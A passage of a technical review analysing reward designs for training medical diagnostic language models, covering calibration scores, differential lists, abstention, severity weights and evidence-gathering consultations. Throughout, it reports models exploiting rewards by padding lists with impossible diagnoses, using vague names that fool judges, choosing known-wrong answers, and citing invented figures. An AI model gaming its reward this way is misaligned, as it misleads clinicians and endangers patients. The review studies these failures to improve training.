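| Ending the investigation early | Share of cases closed while a remaining test could still change treatment | Rises, while unnecessary tests are counted separately |

If only the copy trained with the binary reward gets worse, the reward is the likely cause. If the imitation copy gets worse by the same amount, the training cases are a better explanation. If the shuffled reward has the same effect, the algorithm is a better explanation. If the starting model already performs badly and no version changes much, the cause lies in earlier training. The answer could also differ between behaviours. For example, the reward might make the model drop alternatives but have no effect on testing.

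Researchers would need about 1,600 test cases per version to reliably detect a change from 50% to 55%, or fewer if they compare the versions case by case. They would also need several training runs per reward. A small open model would be enough to establish the mechanism, but not how large its effect is in commercial models. The companies that make those models could estimate that by running the same four measurements on copies saved before and after their own reinforcement learning.

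## Which rewards preserve alternatives and calibrated confidence?

Developers can discourage overconfidence and still check the final answer automatically. They can ask the model to state its confidence or list several diagnoses, then score its whole response against the same reference answer. Several groups have trained models this way. Most of their rewards reduce overconfidence, but fewer preserve alternative diagnoses, and one reward meant to improve calibration favours certainty instead.

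### Scoring the confidence along with the answer

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It subtracts the Brier score from the binary correctness reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

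The reward has two properties. Whatever answer the model gives, it earns most on average by stating the true chance that the answer is correct. And if it always states that chance, it earns most by giving the answer most likely to be correct. To prove both, let p be the chance that the answer is correct. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so

expected reward = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

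Only the last term, (q − p)², depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when q equals p. This proves the first property. The remainder, p², increases with the probability that the answer is correct, which proves the second.

For the chest-pain patient, answering A with 55% confidence earns an average reward of 0.55², or 0.3025. Stating 90% confidence lowers the average to 0.18, and stating 100% lowers it to 0.10. Under the binary reward, all three responses earn an average of 0.55.

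The second property holds only if correctness counts for enough. Suppose a correct answer earned half a point instead of a full one, before subtracting the Brier score. The expected reward for a calibrated answer with probability p of being correct would then be p² − p/2, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. If three diagnoses were equally likely, the model would do better to name a disease it knew to be wrong and state zero confidence, for a reward of zero. With a full point for correctness, the expected reward for a calibrated answer is never negative, so the model can't gain by giving a wrong answer deliberately.

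No fixed bonus for correctness is large enough to guarantee this with the logarithmic score, which adds log q to the reward for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, so the model still does best by stating its true chance of being correct. But the score has no lower bound, and this changes which answer is best. The table assumes calibrated confidence and natural logarithms.

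| Answer | Chance of being correct | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| B | 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| C | 15% | 0.02 | −0.27 |
| A disease the model knows is wrong | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Under the logarithmic version, the best response for this patient is a diagnosis that is certainly wrong, and C earns more than B. The score penalises uncertainty, and a model can avoid this penalty by choosing a diagnosis that is certain to be wrong. Answering A would earn more than a deliberately wrong answer only if A's probability rose to about 65%. A larger bonus for correctness lowers that threshold but never to zero, because the penalty shrinks more slowly than the bonus as p gets smaller.

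Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a toy experiment. They showed a model up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. After training with the logarithmic version, the model gave the invalid answer almost every time, so its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier version, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the trivia dataset, the logarithmic version avoided this failure and was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version (59.5% compared with 62.1%). The researchers designed the toy task to leave the model very uncertain, as a doctor is at the start of a difficult case.

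RLCR corrects the model's confidence but still favours a single answer. Always answering A earns 0.30, and switching to B or C earns less. With a drift penalty of weight 0.1 and calibrated confidence throughout, the best policy answers A 92% of the time, B 6% and C 1.5%. This is somewhat more varied than the 95%, 4% and 0.5% under the binary reward. In the DDXPlus experiment, the Brier penalty didn't make answers more varied.

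A user could try to recover a differential by sampling such a model repeatedly and noting its confidence in each diagnosis. If only one diagnosis can be correct, the confidences in the different diagnoses should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues ran this check on three datasets. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA, where the model had trained. On unfamiliar tasks they exceeded 100% because the model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers, although the excess was smaller than after training with the binary reward.

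A lenient checker would also reward vague answers. If the checker accepted "A or B" as correct whenever the patient had either disease, that answer would earn 0.85², or 0.72, more than twice as much as A alone. Requiring an exact text match prevents this but rejects legitimate synonyms.

### Other rewards for confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) avoids the problem with the logarithmic score by not letting the score influence the answer. The model first answers the question, then treats that answer as fixed and gives a confidence from 0 to 10. Training adjusts only this second step. With the confidence rescaled to a value q between 0 and 1, the reward is log q if the answer was correct and log(1 − q) if it was wrong. Values of exactly 0 and 1 are moved slightly inwards because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Since the answer is already fixed, the model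 can't raise its reward by giving a worse one.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the trivia-question dataset TriviaQA, then tested it on two other datasets without further training.

| Test | ECE before and after | Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.35, 0.02 | 59%, 86% |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0.45, 0.11 | 51%, 66% |
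| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.28, 0.29 | 54%, 64% |

The MedQA result is encouraging because the model's confidence went from useless to moderately informative without any medical training in between. The CommonsenseQA result shows that the improvement in ECE doesn't carry over to every dataset. The researchers also trained the model to give a confidence for each answer on questions with several correct answers, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08. This suggests the method could attach probabilities to the diagnoses in a differential, but it wouldn't add a missing one.

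Damani and colleagues tried a similar restriction with the Brier score. They took a model already trained with the binary reward and trained only its confidence and its written analysis of its uncertainty. Accuracy on HotpotQA held up at 62.0%, and ECE was 0.08 there and 0.25 on other tasks. RLCR, which trained the answer and the confidence together, had lower ECE on both (0.03 and 0.21). They suggest that a model may be a poor starting point for calibration once binary training has narrowed its outputs.

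Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for two confidences, one in its answer (a) and one in its reasoning (r). They start from the RLCR reward and subtract a further penalty, with weights λ₁ and λ₂:

- if the answer is correct, λ₁ × (a − r)²
- if the answer is wrong, λ₂ × r²

RL-ARC is based on the idea that a model should be confident in an answer only if it is also confident in the reasoning behind it. Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics and tested them on other mathematics problems and on six unfamiliar datasets. None of the tests was medical. For Qwen2.5-7B on the unfamiliar datasets, expected calibration error (lower is better) was 0.50 with the binary reward, 0.20 with RLCR and 0.16 with RL-ARC.

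With the additional penalty, the best confidence to state is no longer the true probability. If both weights were 0.1, a model answering A for the chest-pain patient would do best to state 54% instead of 55%, and if both were 1, it would do best to state 44%. A small bias towards caution might help models that are usually overconfident, but it can't explain the whole improvement. When Lee and Lee used only the penalty for wrong answers, ECE on the unfamiliar datasets was slightly lower still, at 0.15. In theory, that penalty alone shouldn't affect the answer's confidence, since the model can avoid it by always stating zero confidence in its reasoning. The benefit must come from how training proceeds, or from chance differences between training runs.

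Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, trained a model to answer questions about medical images. They define confidence (C) as the average probability that the model gave to each token, or piece of text, in its answer. For questions with a fixed set of answers, a correct answer earns an extra C, and a wrong one loses 0.5 × C. This looks like a reward for calibration, since it favours confidence in correct answers and penalises it in wrong ones. But its expected value is

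p × C − 0.5 × (1 − p) × C = C × (1.5p − 0.5)

This is linear in C, so the best confidence is always 0% or 100%. It is 100% if the answer has more than a one-in-three chance of being correct, and 0% if the chance is lower. For the chest-pain patient, the reward therefore favours 100% confidence in A. Because C is the model's own probability of writing the answer, raising it to 100% means the model never writes answer B or answer C.

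The results fit this analysis. CARE was more accurate than the comparison models and had the lowest ECE on all three datasets, at 0.202, 0.115 and 0.290. But adding accuracy and ECE, as in the earlier estimates, gives an average confidence of 97% to 99%, and the confidence scores rose after training. When a model is nearly always certain, any gain in accuracy lowers its ECE, so CARE's lower ECE may be due entirely to its higher accuracy. The researchers didn't test this directly by training a version without the confidence term.

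### Rewarding several diagnoses

To preserve alternatives, the reward has to give credit for naming them. Puri and colleagues extended RLCR to a list of K answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus their average Brier score:

reward = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

where cᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and qᵢ is its confidence. The model must give exactly K different answers, and it loses the whole reward if it repeats one. With one answer, the formula reduces to RLCR.

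The fixed length matters because, in the list-reward experiments, models padded their lists when extra items weren't penalized and dropped plausible diagnoses when they were. Here are the expected rewards for some possible lists for the chest-pain patient, all with calibrated confidence.

| List | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| A | 0.30 |
| A, B | 0.62 |
| A, B, an absurd diagnosis | 0.70 |
| A, B, C | 0.81 |
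| A, B, C, an absurd diagnosis | 0.85 |

If the model could choose the length of its list, it could raise its reward by adding absurd diagnoses with zero confidence, because each would have a perfect Brier score and improve the average. With the length fixed at three, only the third and fourth rows are available. A model that drops C must replace it with a less likely diagnosis, which lowers the expected reward from 0.81 to 0.70.

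*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) lets the length of the list vary instead. Its reward is higher when the correct diagnosis comes earlier in the list and when the list is shorter. A setting controls how strongly the reward favours short lists, and the developers keep it low at first to encourage a broad differential. Varying the length suits patients with different numbers of plausible diagnoses, but raising the setting brings back the incentive to drop C.

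Someone has to choose the fixed length. For the chest-pain patient, the best list of two leaves out C, while a list of ten forces the model to add seven diagnoses with almost no support, which a clinician then has to read. Requiring different answers also doesn't guarantee different diseases. Puri and colleagues compared the text of the answers, so a model could list one disease under two names, and a lenient judge might count both as correct.

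The confidences can also be too high in total. On questions with one correct answer, the developers set the reward to zero if the confidences added up to more than 100%, but a well-calibrated total should often be far lower, because the correct answer may not be on the list. On the version of HotpotQA with missing evidence, the model's three answers included the correct one less than 30% of the time, yet its confidences tended to add up to 100%. The ECE of its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model trained with RLCR to give one answer.

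The reward penalises this habit only weakly. Suppose each of three listed diagnoses has a 10% chance of being correct, which leaves a 70% chance that the patient has something else. Stating 10% for each earns an average of 0.21, while stating 33% for each earns 0.16. The algorithm can learn from that difference only if the probabilities in some sampled responses add up to a lower total. Puri and colleagues say that exploration during training could in principle have overcome the habit but didn't.

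For a patient, this mistake resembles premature closure, because probabilities that add up to 100% leave no room for a disease missing from the list. For the man coughing blood, the model gave pulmonary embolism 45%, pneumonia 35% and tuberculosis 20%. The reference list for that case contains pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. One possible remedy is to require a "none of these" entry with its own probability, so that the list could justifiably total 100%.

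Any diagnosis on the DDXPlus reference list counts as correct, so in the same case a perfectly calibrated model would state 100% for both pneumonia and tuberculosis if it knew that both were listed. A clinician would read those figures as the chance that the patient has each disease. To train a model to estimate that chance, developers need the confirmed diagnosis, not just a list of plausible ones.

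### Credit for declining to answer

Reward schemes that allow abstention usually give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between for "I don't know". If abstaining earns 0.5, the model does best to answer only when its chance of being correct exceeds 50%.

The chest-pain patient shows how crude this is. The model gives A a 55% probability, so it answers A and gets no reward for mentioning doubt. If the credit for abstaining were 0.6, it would decline to answer, and the doctor would learn nothing about A, B or C. Neither response identifies C as the disease to test for.

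Damani and colleagues explain that giving the model half a point for abstaining improved calibration less than RLCR did because the model learns only whether its confidence is above or below the threshold. They also measured its confidence with a prompt that told it never to abstain, so the test did not measure the abstaining it had been trained to do.

A model can most easily exploit this reward by abstaining too often. The untrained model in the DDXPlus experiment put a correct diagnosis first in 24% of cases. If a model at that level could earn half a point by abstaining, it would roughly double its reward by declining every case, and it might then stop attempting the cases it needed to learn from. Training on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable problems, as in the mathematics experiment that restored refusals, avoids this if abstaining is rewarded only on the unanswerable ones. But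 someone then has to decide in advance which cases are unanswerable. This is hard in medicine because the evidence may support a differential but not a single diagnosis.

### Rewards with several parts

Other developers keep the reward for a correct answer and add rewards for how the model reasons or communicates. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, call their version clinical-objective relative policy optimisation (CRPO). The total is

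10 × accuracy + clinical reasoning + 0.5 × consistency

The clinical reasoning part gives 1 point if the response has separate sections for diagnostic reasoning and conclusion, and the reasoning section separates intuitive from analytical thinking. It gives another half point if the conclusion refers back to the reasoning. The consistency part measures the share of the text that is usable, which discourages drifting into another language. None of these parts scores confidence.

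The researchers trained one 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MedQA with this reward and another with an ordinary reward for accuracy and format. They then used language models to count features of the reasoning.

| Average per response | Untrained | Ordinary reward | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong options rejected with a reason, MedQA | 2.50 | 2.43 | 2.77 |
| Wrong options rejected with a reason, MedMCQA | 1.84 | 1.75 | 2.79 |
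| Returns to an earlier step to correct it, MedQA | 0.66 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| Unsupported or invented claims, MedQA | 0.69 | 1.21 | 1.06 |

The model trained with the ordinary reward discussed the other options about as much as before, which is some evidence against the claim that such training quickly removes them from the reasoning. CRPO increased this discussion. But the count covers reasons for *rejecting* other options, which suits an exam question with one correct answer. For the chest-pain patient before the blood test, a well-argued rejection of C would be premature closure. Longer reasoning also gives the judges more to count, and both trained models invented more than the untrained one.

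CRPO's clinical reasoning reward is also easy to satisfy without reasoning well. A model can write the required sections and cross-reference them after it has settled on an answer. Accuracy is weighted heavily enough that good form can't make up for a wrong answer. But when all the sampled answers to a question are correct, or all are wrong, only their form and consistency scores differ, so the algorithm reinforces only those qualities.

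*Doctor-R1* (2025) scores each turn of a conversation on eight criteria, one of which penalises unwarranted certainty. A correct final diagnosis receives a reward of 1, and a partly correct one receives 0.5, for example when the leading diagnosis is wrong but the differential includes the right one. For the chest-pain patient, naming A first and listing B and C would score 0.775 on average, compared with 0.55 for A alone. This gives the model an incentive to keep C, although it could exploit the reward with a very long differential unless the grader penalises this.

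*MamaReason* gives partial credit to a single answer. A diagnosis that matches the reference differential earns 0.40 of the diagnosis score, even if it isn't the main reference diagnosis. If every reference differential for patients like this one contained all three diseases, answering A would earn 0.73 and answering C would earn 0.49. This gap of 0.24 is smaller than the gap of 0.40 under the binary reward, so training would remove C more slowly. But A would still earn the most, and adding C to the answer would not increase the reward. Because the scoring relies on matching words, it may also reward similarity to the reference's wording more than understanding of the disease.

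When several parts change together, it is hard to tell which helped. *KlinikeBench* (2026) has a cleaner design, comparing two training runs that differ only in whether the reward covers just the diagnosis or other parts of the consultation too.

### Weighting a missed diagnosis by its harm

None of the rewards described so far depends on how dangerous C is. In *RadHiera*, Du, Yang and Li (2025) used a reward that accounts for severity to train a model to write radiology reports. For each condition, the model gains a weight w for reporting it correctly and loses w for missing it or reporting it wrongly. Dangerous conditions, such as a collapsed lung, have larger weights.

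On a large set of chest X-rays, combining the severity reward with a reward for consistency between the findings and the conclusion raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false findings, to 0.394, compared with 0.368 without the severity reward. With the severity reward but not the consistency reward, the score was 0.359, so severity weighting didn't improve it by itself. An overall F1 score can't show whether the model missed fewer of the dangerous conditions.

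A more basic limitation of the formula is that a larger weight doesn't make the model report a dangerous condition at a lower probability. If a condition has probability p and weight w, the average reward is w × p − w × (1 − p) for reporting it and −w × p for leaving it out. The weight cancels out, so reporting is better only when p is above one third. A model that followed this rule for the chest-pain patient would leave out C at 15%, even if C's weight were a thousand times that of A. The weights can still direct more of the training towards dangerous conditions.

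To do that, the reward has to penalise a miss more than a false alarm. Suppose the model loses 1 point for wrongly reporting a condition, and correctly reporting a condition scores 19 points more than missing it. The model should then report any condition with a probability above 1/20, which matches the 5% treatment threshold for C in the earlier example. *TrustMed-RL* also scores the overlap between the model's diagnoses and the reference so that missed conditions lower the score more than unsupported ones do. This favours including doubtful diagnoses in general, whereas the clinical threshold differs from one disease to another.

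Weighting by harm would also create new ways to exploit the reward. For example, a model could report every dangerous disease in every patient. The penalty for false alarms would have to be large enough to prevent this, and people would have to agree on how many unnecessary investigations are acceptable to avoid one missed case.

### Is the problem the outcome or the unqualified answer?

The table compares the main designs. The accuracy figures compare each design with training on correctness alone, except for Rewarding Doubt, where they compare the model before and after training.

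| Reward | Behaviour it addresses | Top-1 accuracy | How a model could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Overstating confidence | 62.1% compared with 63.0% (trivia); 72.7% compared with 72.9% (mathematics) | Vague answers that cover several diseases |
| Several answers with confidence | Giving one answer only, losing the alternatives, overstating confidence | 43% compared with 50% (DDXPlus) | One disease under two names |
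| Rewarding Doubt | Overstating confidence | 63.1% before and after (trivia); 50.7% and 51.6% (MedQA) | Few ways, because the answer is fixed |
| RL-ARC | Overstating confidence | 56.5% compared with 56.9% (mathematics) | Understating confidence in the reasoning |
| CARE | None reliably | No direct comparison | Certainty in any answer with more than a one-in-three chance |
| Half a point for abstaining | Ending the investigation early, in part | 62.1% compared with 63.0% (trivia) | Declining every difficult case |
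| CRPO | Losing the alternatives, in the reasoning only | 52.4% compared with 50.4% (MedQA) | The right headings without a real comparison |
| Severity weights in RadHiera | Losing the alternatives, if they are dangerous | Not measured | Wording that satisfies the automatic labeller |

Rewards for confidence lower accuracy by about a percentage point or less. The larger drop on DDXPlus seems to come from asking the model for a list, not from the reward.

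RLCR, Rewarding Doubt and the reward for several answers all judge the model only by outcomes, and each corrects a flaw that the binary reward does not. The problem therefore comes from rewarding a single unqualified answer, not from rewarding outcomes. A reward of that kind gives no credit for expressing uncertainty or offering a second choice.

A developer could also score the probabilities for the whole differential against the confirmed diagnosis. The penalty would be the sum, across diseases, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for the confirmed disease and 0 for the others. For the chest-pain patient, stating 55%, 30% and 15% gives an average penalty of 0.585, the lowest possible. Stating 100% for A gives 0.90, and dropping C while raising A and B in proportion gives 0.62. The reward would still depend only on the outcome, and a model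 would score best by giving the complete differential.

Such a score would penalize dropping C only slightly when C is rare. If the probabilities were 60%, 38% and 2%, dropping C would raise the penalty by 0.0006, which might be too small to affect training. The logarithmic score would penalize the omission much more heavily, because its penalty grows without limit as the stated probability of the true disease approaches zero. It would also be safer here than in the toy experiment, because the model would have to give a probability for every disease and so couldn't select a known wrong answer for scoring. Damani and colleagues consider it generally impractical to score every possible answer when there are very many, so a developer would need a limited set of diseases and an entry for everything else.

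Even a perfect probability for C wouldn't reflect how much C matters. A harmless rash and a fatal heart condition, each with a probability of 2%, would have the same effect on the score. People have to specify how harmful it would be to miss each disease, because the confirmed diagnosis shows only which one the patient had.

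## What should be rewarded when the model gathers the evidence?

A model that questions patients and orders tests has to choose each step and decide when it has enough evidence. Developers can reward those choices separately or reward only the final diagnosis. Rewarding only the diagnosis can lead the model to stop too early or order needless tests, depending on how heavily each step is penalized.

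### One score for a whole consultation

Suppose a model asks the chest-pain patient ten questions, orders the blood test for C and then gives the right diagnosis. Under GRPO, every word the model wrote gets the same advantage, so a question about the patient's pets gets as much credit as the blood test. The difference does emerge over many consultations, because the model is right in 66% of those with the test and 55% of those without it. But a researcher would need about 320 consultations of each kind to detect that difference reliably, and a long consultation has dozens of steps to compare.

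The penalty for each step determines what the model should eventually learn. In this table, a correct diagnosis earns 1 and each test subtracts its penalty from the reward.

| Possible test | Gain in the chance of being right | Test is free | Test costs 0.05 | Test costs 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test, patient at 55/30/15 | 10.75 points | Order | Order | Skip |
| Blood test, patient at 60/38/2 | None | No preference | Skip | Skip |
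| A test that rarely corrects the answer | 0.1 points | Order | Skip | Skip |

If the reward carries no penalty for ordering tests, the model should order any test that might correct its answer. If each test carries a penalty of 0.15, the model should skip the blood test even when C has a probability of 15%. Ordering the test in the second row can't raise the expected reward, whatever the penalty, because the result never changes the model's answer.

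A reward given only at the end could still set the right incentive if it counted the harm of missing C and the burden of each test in the same units. But it would not make the useful steps easier to identify during training, so some developers also reward individual findings or tests.

### Rewarding the decisive findings

In *Learning What Matters*, Li, Shung and Stadie argue that rewarding only final accuracy makes models gather information indiscriminately, because they never learn which findings mattered. In their alternative, SIFT, a language model first splits each patient's record into single findings, and another, given the confirmed diagnosis, scores each one from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a hallmark of the disease). The model in training then has at most seven turns to order tests, in its own words, from a simulator that holds the record.

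In most of the training runs, a correct diagnosis received a reward of 0.5 plus the share of the total importance score that the model had uncovered, and a wrong one received nothing. Using all seven turns reduced the reward by 0.05.

None of the models learned from accuracy alone, so the experiments don't directly test the claim about accuracy rewards. Li and colleagues compared SIFT with the untrained model and with a version rewarded for every fact it found, important or not. That version collected more facts and more irrelevant ones, as its reward encouraged. The claim is plausible when ordering a test has almost no downside, but the models in the blood-cancer study stopped without requesting most of the last round's information.

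The researchers also examined whether the quality of the evidence mattered more than the quantity. They had GPT-5.1 make the final diagnosis in 81 rare-disease cases from the facts each version had collected. The share of hallmark findings among those facts predicted a correct diagnosis (p < 0.001), but total coverage (p = 0.077) and the share of irrelevant facts (p = 0.107) were not significant predictors. This favours quality, although cases with clear hallmark findings are probably easier to diagnose anyway, and a p-value of 0.077 is weak grounds for dismissing coverage.

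SIFT raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 34.9% to 39.5% on the rare diseases and from 48.0% to 54.1% on 75 emergency cases of three common abdominal diseases. A second model, Kimi-K2.5, gained about as much. With so few cases, each gain amounts to three to five patients. The trained Qwen model did better than any other on gallbladder inflammation (74%) but worse than any other on pancreatitis (35%), which doctors diagnose from a combination of findings, none decisive by itself.

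SIFT's scores favour confirming the right diagnosis over ruling out the others. On the abdominal cases, an absent finding scores 0 by default. Under that rule, a negative blood test in a chest-pain patient who has A would add nothing to the reward, even though it justifies dropping C. The reward also encourages the model to continue after the diagnosis is clear. Each extra turn lowers the reward by only 0.007, so another test that confirms A produces a net gain if it uncovers even 1% of the total importance score.

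### Rewarding a ranked list and the tests that divide it

*Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes a reward for both the differential and the choice of tests. The task is pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. In the first stage, the model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue under the microscope. It then ranks up to ten possible diagnoses and requests laboratory tests, such as stains and genetic tests. In the second stage, it reads the results and gives a final diagnosis. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 959 Chinese cases.

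If the correct diagnosis is in position i of a list of n, the model earns

e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

where τ is 0.8 in the first stage and 1.5 in the second. The model earns nothing if the correct diagnosis is missing. It gets a bonus of 0.1 if a larger language model, acting as judge, decides that the requested tests can distinguish between the listed diagnoses. A list with one entry gives the tests nothing to distinguish, so it should not earn the bonus. The table gives the expected first-stage reward for the chest-pain patient.

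| List | Without the bonus | With the bonus, if the list can earn it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| A, B | 0.494 | 0.594 |
| A, B, C | 0.474 | 0.574 |

Without the bonus, the best list contains only A. The position weights add up to one, so the expected reward is a weighted average of the probabilities of the listed diseases, and adding a less likely disease lowers it. A smaller τ reduces this loss, but extra entries still never raise the expected reward.

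The bonus makes a list of two diagnoses score higher than a single diagnosis, but the best list still leaves out C. Both longer lists can earn the bonus, so even a much larger one would leave the list of A and B scoring higher than the list of A, B and C. The best response is to list A and B and request a test that distinguishes them, which the blood test for C does not do. If the judge mistakenly gave the bonus to a list with one entry, A alone would earn 0.65 and become the best choice again.

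The trained model's lists averaged 7.39 entries, much longer than this optimum. The prompt allowed up to ten, and when many diagnoses are about equally likely, the length of the list hardly affects the reward. A version trained with a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis anywhere in the list averaged 9.56 entries but included the correct diagnosis slightly less often (62.4% compared with 64.8%). Its final diagnosis was also correct less often (31.4% compared with 38.2%).

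On the same 386 test cases, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate worked answers listed the right diagnosis in 49.6% and chose it at the end in 30.1%, so reinforcement learning did better than imitation at this size. The researchers didn't test the untrained 7-billion-parameter model on these cases, so the total gain from training is unknown. The figures for the model trained with reinforcement learning imply that in at least a quarter of cases it listed the right diagnosis but didn't choose it after seeing the test results, and more tests might not have helped in those cases.

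The model exploited the reward in two ways. It added rare diseases to its list of diagnoses in every case, because one of them would occasionally be right. Some were impossible for the patient's sex. It also used vague names that the judge accepted as a match for many different diseases. The researchers added a penalty of 0.3 for either trick. To detect vagueness, the judge compares each entry with the wrong diagnoses the original pathologists considered, and rejects an entry that fits most of them. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of these wrong diagnoses, so the judge had less to compare entries with in the others.

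The bonus was also the only reward for choosing tests well. The simulator ran offline, so during training a well-chosen test could not raise the reward by improving the final diagnosis. The number of stages was fixed too, so the model did not decide when to stop.

### Correct answers that don't depend on the evidence

A model can also gather evidence and then ignore it. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical exam questions by searching guidelines, drug information and research abstracts. Before answering, the model had to summarise its evidence and cite a retrieved document for every claim. They first trained it to imitate well-supported answers, then trained two versions further with different rewards. One version earned a reward only for the correct answer. The other earned that reward only if its cited documents also supported every claim. It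 also received smaller rewards for the strength of that support and the relevance of its searches, and a small penalty for each search.

| Version | Accuracy | Claims uncited or not supported by their citations | Accuracy with irrelevant documents swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 61.3% |
| Then reward for the answer only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 69.4% |
| Then full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 58.5% |

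Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy by five points and nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. Both versions started from the same model, which is good evidence that the choice of reward caused the difference between them. The same pattern appeared in a 14-billion-parameter model, where the share of unsupported claims rose from 15.2% to 30.5% with the answer-only reward and fell to 4.3% with the full reward.

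In one published example, the answer-only model recommended the right diabetes drugs after a single search. It added from memory that one of them cut major cardiovascular events by 38%. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. A doctor who trusted the model's figure would overestimate the benefit, but the answer earned the full reward because the recommendation was correct.

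The last column suggests that the answer-only model had largely stopped relying on its searches. When the researchers replaced the retrieved documents with ones for unrelated questions, its accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 for the full-reward model. This resembles premature closure, since the model seems to settle on an answer regardless of what it finds. But exam questions contain everything needed to answer them, and ignoring irrelevant documents is sensible if the model can answer correctly without them. The full-reward model's larger loss is a sign that it uses evidence, but it is also a weakness, because ideally the model would have identified the documents as irrelevant.

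A requirement to support every claim also doesn't make a model look for alternatives. For the chest-pain patient, the model could meet the requirement by citing a guideline stating that A is the most common cause of such findings, then answer A without searching for C.

### Long consultations with simulated patients

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on whole consultations. They generated about 57,000 cases, and a second copy of Gemini played the patient for up to 60 turns. After each conversation, the model submitted a diagnosis, a differential, a management plan and notes.

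The model could earn at most 3 points, with up to 1 for the management plan, 0.67 for the diagnosis, and 0.33 each for communication, documentation, conversational style and thoroughness of the history. It lost points for errors such as invented facts and harmful advice. In adversarial cases, where the patient misled the doctor or played down symptoms, it lost 2 points for missing a critical screening question and 3 for missing a danger sign.

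A reward for thoroughness needs to be paired with a penalty for length. Liévin and colleagues report that without a limit on length, the model worked through symptoms exhaustively instead of asking questions that tested a hypothesis. They therefore added a penalty that rose from 0.1 point at 30 turns to 1 point at 40. Even with the penalty, the median consultation grew from about 18 turns to 23. Theirs is the most direct report of indiscriminate questioning in any of these projects, but their reward explicitly favoured a full history, so the result doesn't show that rewarding accuracy would have the same effect.

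| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good differential with the right diagnosis, ordinary cases | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Good differential with the right diagnosis, adversarial cases | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a critical question, adversarial cases | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a danger sign, adversarial cases | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency, adversarial cases | 4.0% | 4.5% |
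| Correct diagnosis, AgentClinic cases based on exam questions | 81.4% | 85.6% (not significant) |
| Correct diagnosis, AgentClinic cases based on hospital records | 53.5% | 60.0% (not significant) |

The researchers describe the fall in missed danger signs as "rigorous mitigation of premature closure". The fall is large, but the training reward penalised these omissions, and the test used the same case generator and automatic graders as training. The model still missed a danger sign in almost a third of adversarial cases. AgentClinic, an earlier benchmark with its own cases and simulated patients, is a more independent test, and the gains there could be due to chance.

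The physicians' judgements are stronger evidence. Physicians who did not know which model was which compared consultations by the trained and untrained models on 97 clinician-designed cases. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of cases and found its information-gathering more complete in 90.7%. They did not count unnecessary questions, so a model could have done better in this comparison just by asking more.

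None of these results isolates the effect of the reward. The only baseline was Gemini before this training, and a copy trained in the same simulator on diagnostic accuracy alone might also have improved.

### Can a simulated patient teach a model when to stop?

The right time to stop asking questions depends on how often the next answer would change the decision, and the designers of a simulation set that frequency. In one ResidencyRL case, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips because of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug she started two weeks earlier. The simulated patient mentions only "a blood pressure pill" until the doctor asks for its name. Cases built around a withheld fact made up 15% of the training mixture. Suppose an additional, specific question uncovers a decisive fact in 15% of simulated patients but only 1% of real ones, and the burden of asking it is one twentieth of the benefit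 of learning the fact. The model should then ask the question in the simulator but not in the clinic.

ResidencyRL's model can request tests in its management plan but never sees a result, so it learns only when to stop asking questions. SIFT's simulator returns results but sometimes invents them. One patient had swallowed mercury, and his record contained a urine measurement but no blood level. Across 16 runs in which the model requested the blood level, the simulator's answers ranged from a normal 2.3 micrograms per litre to 185, which it described as requiring immediate treatment. For another patient, whose pancreatitis came from gallstones, the simulator invented a CT scan in three of four runs. Two of the invented scans showed no gallstones, and in both runs the model reached the wrong diagnosis.

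A simulator with access to the diagnosis can also make a poor request look like a good one. In a published example from the pathology project, the correct diagnosis was Kaposi sarcoma, a tumour caused by the virus HHV-8. The trained model's ten suggestions didn't include it, and eight of them were metastatic tumours. The model then requested genetic tests, naming general techniques but no virus. A real laboratory would have needed to know which virus to test for, but the results still came back positive for HHV-8, and the model changed its diagnosis to Kaposi sarcoma.

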